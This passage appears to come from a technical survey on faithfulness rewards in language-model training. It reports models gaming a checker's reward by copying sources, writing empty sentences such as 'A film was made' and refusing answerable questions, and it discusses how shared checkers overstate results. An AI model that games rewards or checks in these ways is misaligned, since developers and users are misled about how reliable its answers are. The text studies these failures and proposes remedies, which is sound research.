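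Plotting the four models' scores against how much they copy gives a baseline curve for other methods. Two methods designed to improve faithfulness scored 87.2 and 86.3 percent, compared with 83.3 for an ordinary model. One of them trained the model only on words that a checker found factual. Both copied slightly more than the ordinary model. At those levels of copying, a straight line between the two nearest points on the curve gives 87.8 and 87.5 percent, so neither method beat the baseline.

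Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from copying, which is slightly stronger than their numbers support. The curve is nearly flat in this range, so the extra copying would account for less than one point of the gain. But a developer could have done as well by choosing training examples that copy more, without using any faithfulness method.

They also used a checker to get the opposite result. They fine-tuned it on human labels, then selected the least copied output from all four models that it classified as faithful. The selected headlines took only 65 percent of their words from the source but scored 84.2 percent, about 2.5 points above the curve. The checker helped because the selection rule explicitly favoured new wording.

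### Why a support reward pays for copying

After training, Roit and colleagues' summaries took somewhat more of their words from the articles but copied few long passages. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found a different result for longer answers, which a model writes from retrieved passages in response to questions. They used the most common faithfulness reward, the share of an answer's sentences that a checker accepts. They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words are in runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages, and authored otherwise.

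Let ρ be the share of copied sentences in an answer of n sentences, s_c the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and s_a the same share for authored ones. The checker then accepts ρ × n × s_c copied sentences and (1 − ρ) × n × s_a authored ones. Dividing the total by n gives the reward:

R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a).

As long as the checker accepts sentences copied from the source more often than sentences the model writes itself, the model raises its expected reward each time it replaces one of its own sentences with a copied one.

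Human labels on 131,087 sentences from RAGTruth show how large the incentive to copy is. Annotators found errors in 1.9 percent of copied sentences and 12.2 percent of authored ones, so s_c is 0.981 and s_a is 0.878. If a model raises its share of copied sentences from 0.3 to 0.8, its reward rises from about 0.91 to 0.96, even though its authored sentences are no better. To get the same increase without copying more, it would have to cut the error rate of its authored sentences from 12.2 to about 4.8 percent, which is surely harder to learn.

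Even a perfect checker would reward copying, because copied sentences are supported more often. Earlier experiments suggest that overlap bias could strengthen the incentive to copy, but the RAGTruth figures show no sign of this. On RAGTruth questions, the checker used in training found gaps of 4 to 10 points between copied and authored sentences, compared with about 10 points in the human labels, though the labelled answers came from different models.

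### What the trained models did

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, with the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck as the checker. The prompt told the model to answer in its own words. They used GRPO, the method described in the previous section, and DPO, which learns from pairs of answers in which the checker prefers one to the other. The table gives results on ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers:

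| Training | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |
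| DPO, pairs that copy equally | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8 |

Exact match is the share of the short reference answers that appear in the model's answer. A sentence is "empty" if the checker accepts it even when given only the question, as with "Something is happening to the library" in the Harwick example. The percentage of empty sentences is out of the authored sentences that the checker accepts.

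With plain GRPO, the reward was close to its maximum, but the answers became much less useful. The model copied one or two sentences and stopped, and 81 percent of its answers contained no sentence of its own. Adding a KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled.

The copy penalty subtracted a small amount from the reward for copied words, just enough to cancel the advantage in the formula above. The model then declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions. The checker still accepted 92 percent of the model's sentences, so it must have accepted most of these refusals. Across all the models and question sets, when a model trained with this penalty refused, an LLM judge found that the passages at least partly answered the question 47 percent of the time. In those cases, a refusal that says the passages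 don't answer the question makes an unsupported claim about the source. A perfect checker would still have rewarded copying, but it would have prevented many of these refusals.

Llama 3.1 8B learned a different shortcut under plain GRPO. It settled on sentences such as "A film was made" and "A song was released", and earned a reward of 99.8 with answers of about eight words and an exact match of 0.5. It hardly copied, so removing the incentive to copy would not have prevented this outcome.

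GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, which makes it harder for models to learn anything better. In samples from the untrained models, many sentences were in answers that GRPO would leave unchanged. Of the rest, it would reinforce 58.8 percent of the empty sentences, 72.0 percent of the copied ones and only slightly more, 75.5 percent, of those that were authored, informative and supported.

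### Paying only for what the model writes

The remedy Pham and colleagues propose is authored-sentence credit. A sentence earns credit only if the model didn't copy it, the question alone doesn't support it, and the passages do. For a sentence that passes all three tests, the credit depends on the checker's probability p:

credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5.

This is 0 at p = 0.5, about 0.58 at 0.75 and 1 at certainty. The algorithm then compares each sentence with all the sentences the model wrote for the same question, instead of comparing whole answers. Suppose the only sentences sampled about the Harwick library are these four, and the checker gives the last one a probability of 0.9:

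| Sentence | Result of the tests | Credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harwick library will close on 3 June for repairs to its roof. | Copied | 0 | −0.58 |
| Something is happening to the library. | Empty | 0 | −0.58 |
| The council will pay for the work out of this year's budget. | Unsupported | 0 | −0.58 |
| Readers can hand in their loans at the town hall while builders mend the roof. | Passes | 0.85 | 1.73 |

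Training would make only the last sentence more likely. It would discourage the exact quotation as strongly as the invented budget, which is questionable for legal or medical answers where precise wording matters. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary faithfulness reward already suits applications where quotation is desirable.

They trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five question sets, three of them not used in training. A separate language model, Gemma 4 31B, judged the authored sentences. The share it found unsupported fell by a median of 38 percent, and the number of supported authored sentences per answer, as counted by the smaller MiniCheck, rose by a median of 46 percent. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average error rate fell from 4.7 to 2.9 percent. Exact match on ASQA stayed within a point of its original level for all four models.

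Other rewards also reduced the error rate of authored sentences, by 31 to 36 percent in the median case. But in 55 of 60 results, the models copied more, refused more, wrote emptier sentences or gave much shorter answers. Authored-sentence credit made individual sentences more reliable, but two LLM judges rated its whole answers about equal to the untrained models' answers, with win rates of 51.0 and 49.1 percent. In a small blind comparison of 75 pairs, people preferred its answers in 22, the untrained models' answers in 12, and neither in 41.

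Human labels confirm that the sentences improved but suggest a smaller improvement than Gemma's labels do. For each of 250 questions, annotators checked one authored sentence from Llama 3.1 8B before training and one from after, without knowing which model had written each. They found 33.2 percent unsupported before training and 24.8 percent after, a reduction of a quarter. On the same model and question set, Gemma's figures were 27.9 and 17.4 percent, a reduction of 38 percent. With only 250 questions, the human estimate is uncertain enough that the two reductions may not differ.

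The method doesn't reward declining to answer, even when the passages don't contain the answer, so the models learned to answer most of the questions that the untrained models had rightly refused. On 181 such pairs, the judge preferred the trained model's answer only 32 percent of the time. The copy test also compares strings of words, so it counts a close paraphrase as authored. The trained models didn't exploit this much, since they wrote fewer near-copies than the untrained ones in 17 of 20 settings. But most of the training runs weren't repeated, and a larger model or one trained for longer might learn to exploit it.

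### Other rewards that helped

Several other groups report that faithfulness or factuality rewards improved their models, though they usually combined these rewards with another goal. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) split long answers into claims and checked each against web search results, so their reward measures factuality more than faithfulness to a given source. When they rewarded only the share of correct claims, the model wrote shorter answers. When they also rewarded detail, the model could drift off the subject. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it said that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

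Their final reward for an answer with T claims, F of them supported, was

F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the original model's answer, otherwise 0).

The weights λ and μ set how much detail and overall quality count, and an LLM judge decided whether the new answer was better. An answer with a single supported claim scores only 0.5 on the first term, while one with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.82. The short answer would have scored higher under a simple percentage of supported claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar design, with an added reward for answers that people would prefer and a penalty for excessive length.

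Three papers from 2026 reward the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its answer. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) trained a checker to judge whether each step followed from the supplied text. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used Vectara's HHEM-2.1 to score each sentence of the reasoning. When HHEM-2.1 rejected a sentence, the model started again from the point just before that sentence.

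*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks steps against the evidence that the dataset lists as necessary for each question, which leaves less to a checker's judgement. Its reward for the answer depends on how good the model was at the start of training. If the model was right on a share x of questions and wrong on a share y, a correct answer scores y, a refusal scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −x. A model that started at 60 percent right and 30 percent wrong would gain by guessing instead of refusing only when its chance of being right was above two-thirds. This reward avoids the problem that authored-sentence credit has with refusals.

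| Work | Reported result | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 23.1 points fewer hallucinated claims and 23% more facts than the original model | The original version of VeriScore, a program that checks claims with a language model and web search |
| GRACE, 8-billion-parameter model | Faithful steps up from 76.1 to 79.1% and from 77.5 to 79.8%, compared with rewarding only the answer | Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B |
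| Nie and colleagues, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Faithful answers up from 66.2 to 79.8% and accuracy from 44.9 to 62.3, compared with the original model | An LLM judge for faithfulness, reference answers for accuracy |
| Gui and colleagues | 4.7 points fewer wrong answers and 1.6 points more correct ones than earlier reinforcement learning methods | Reference answers |

The results based on reference answers are the hardest to explain as artifacts of a checker, but they measure correctness, and a correct answer can lack support from the source. The faithfulness results depend more on the judge. Chen and colleagues trained with a faster version of the same program that graded the trained model. They regard the change of version as partial evidence that the model hadn't merely adapted to one judge, and it seems to be partial evidence at most.

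In the model Nie and colleagues tested, GRPO without step rewards raised the faithfulness of answers to 77.3 percent, but accuracy fell to 38.7 percent. Adding step rewards raised faithfulness by only another 2.5 points but improved accuracy greatly. In *GRACE*, the gain was largest for the smallest model. Rewarding only the answer lowered that model's share of faithful steps from 67.7 to 63.6 percent, as measured with Qwen, while adding the step reward raised it to 74.6 percent.

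### One checker at several stages

The judges in *GRACE* were not independent of the reward. The checker was trained on labels that three language models agreed on, including Qwen3.5-27B and a Gemma 4 model. If these models miss the same kinds of error, the checker would learn to miss them too, the reward would not correct them in the trained model, and the judges would overlook them in the results.

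A developer takes a greater risk by using the same checker to filter training data, compute rewards and grade results than by using a different checker for each. Suppose each checker accepts 30 percent of unsupported claims. If the three checkers' errors are independent, the chance that all three accept a given unsupported claim is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. With a single checker, the chance is still 30 percent, because it will accept the same claim every time.

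A model can then get a perfect final grade while still making unsupported claims. Suppose that of 100 claims, 80 are supported, 10 contain errors that the checker always catches, and 10 contain errors that it never catches. Filtering out the errors it catches leaves 90 claims, 11 percent of them unsupported. If a model learns from these claims, a reward from the same checker would not discourage the remaining errors, and the checker would grade the model's output as 100 percent faithful.

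Roit and colleagues used the same NLI model to select training data for one of their comparison summarisers, to reward others, and to grade them all. Selecting the data this way raised the share of summaries that the NLI model accepted by 10.6 points. The share that people judged to be supported rose by only 4.0 points, which was within the margin of error. The NLI scores alone would have greatly overstated how well the selection worked.

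Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, used one NLI model for the first two stages but not the third. Their medical agent searches for evidence, lists claims with citations and then answers. They used the NLI model to remove training examples with poorly supported claims and, during reinforcement learning, to score each claim against its cited documents. If any claim scored too low, the agent got no credit for a correct answer and received a penalty.

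GPT-5.5 graded the results because grading with the NLI model would have been circular. After the initial training on filtered examples, 16.5 percent of the agent's claims had no citation or no support in the documents they cited. Rewarding only correct answers raised this share to 31.8 percent, while the full reward lowered it to 4.7 percent. Accuracy was about 75 percent with either reward, up from 69.6 percent. Two physicians judged 300 cited claims from the two rewarded versions and found 29.9 percent unsupported with the correctness-only reward and 5.2 percent with the full reward. The sample deliberately included many claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected, so these rates don't apply to all the agent's claims, but they confirm a large difference between the two versions.

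*MedAgent-R1* also reports checks for the shortcuts described earlier. The agent's claims overlapped only slightly more with the evidence than before reinforcement learning (0.34 against 0.31, where 1 is a complete match). They also named about as many specific medical terms as the claims of the agent rewarded only for answers. Requiring correct answers probably helped, since a model can't choose the right treatment by copying one irrelevant sentence. Training with two other NLI models gave similar results, so the gain didn't depend on one model's peculiarities.

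### Held-out checkers, human samples and updated checkers

A held-out checker, which evaluates a model but plays no part in training it, can expose a model that has learned to exploit one checker's mistakes. It is much less useful when the training objective itself rewards the wrong behavior. The copying experiments used the smaller MiniCheck as a held-out checker. After plain GRPO, the share of authored sentences it accepted rose from 82.5 to 96.1 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 83.0 to 99.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers consisted largely of sentences like "A film was made". Judged by these scores alone, training would have looked like a great success. The drop in exact match and the collapse in answer length, which take almost no effort to measure, revealed the problem.

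The two versions of MiniCheck were also trained on very similar data, so they are likely to share many errors. Gemma and AlignScore were better choices for an independent check. AlignScore, which was trained on a different mixture of tasks, also gave higher support scores with authored-sentence credit in 19 of 20 settings. Even so, the earlier experiments on correlated errors give reason to doubt that any two checkers fail independently.

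Human-labeled samples are the best protection against shared errors, but they have to be larger as models improve. The check on Llama 3.1 8B needed only 250 pairs of sentences because about a third of the untrained model's sentences were unsupported. Annotators would have to label roughly 1,800 sentences from each version of Qwen3.5-9B to have an 80 percent chance of confirming its drop from 4.7 to 2.9 percent. Labeling mainly the kinds of sentence that became more common during training would take less work, since the new errors are most likely to be there. Such a sample can reveal a shortcut, but it would need reweighting to give the overall error rate.

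Developers can also update the checker as the model changes. Roit and colleagues describe earlier work by Stiennon and colleagues, who repeatedly asked people to compare summaries from the latest version of a model and retrained the reward model on their answers. The new labels cover the model's current errors, including any that training has made more common, but people have to supply them for every round and every new task.

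*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) describes an attempt to automate the updates. One model writes hallucinated answers that are hard to detect, and a detector trains on them. When the reward depended only on fooling the detector, the writing model learned to earn it by writing faithful answers. The training data labelled these as hallucinations, so the detector appeared to fail whenever it correctly accepted one, and it then learned from the wrong labels. The researchers then rewarded only answers that also passed further tests, one of which is that a claim must contradict the source. If another checker judges whether it does, that checker's errors enter the detector's training data.
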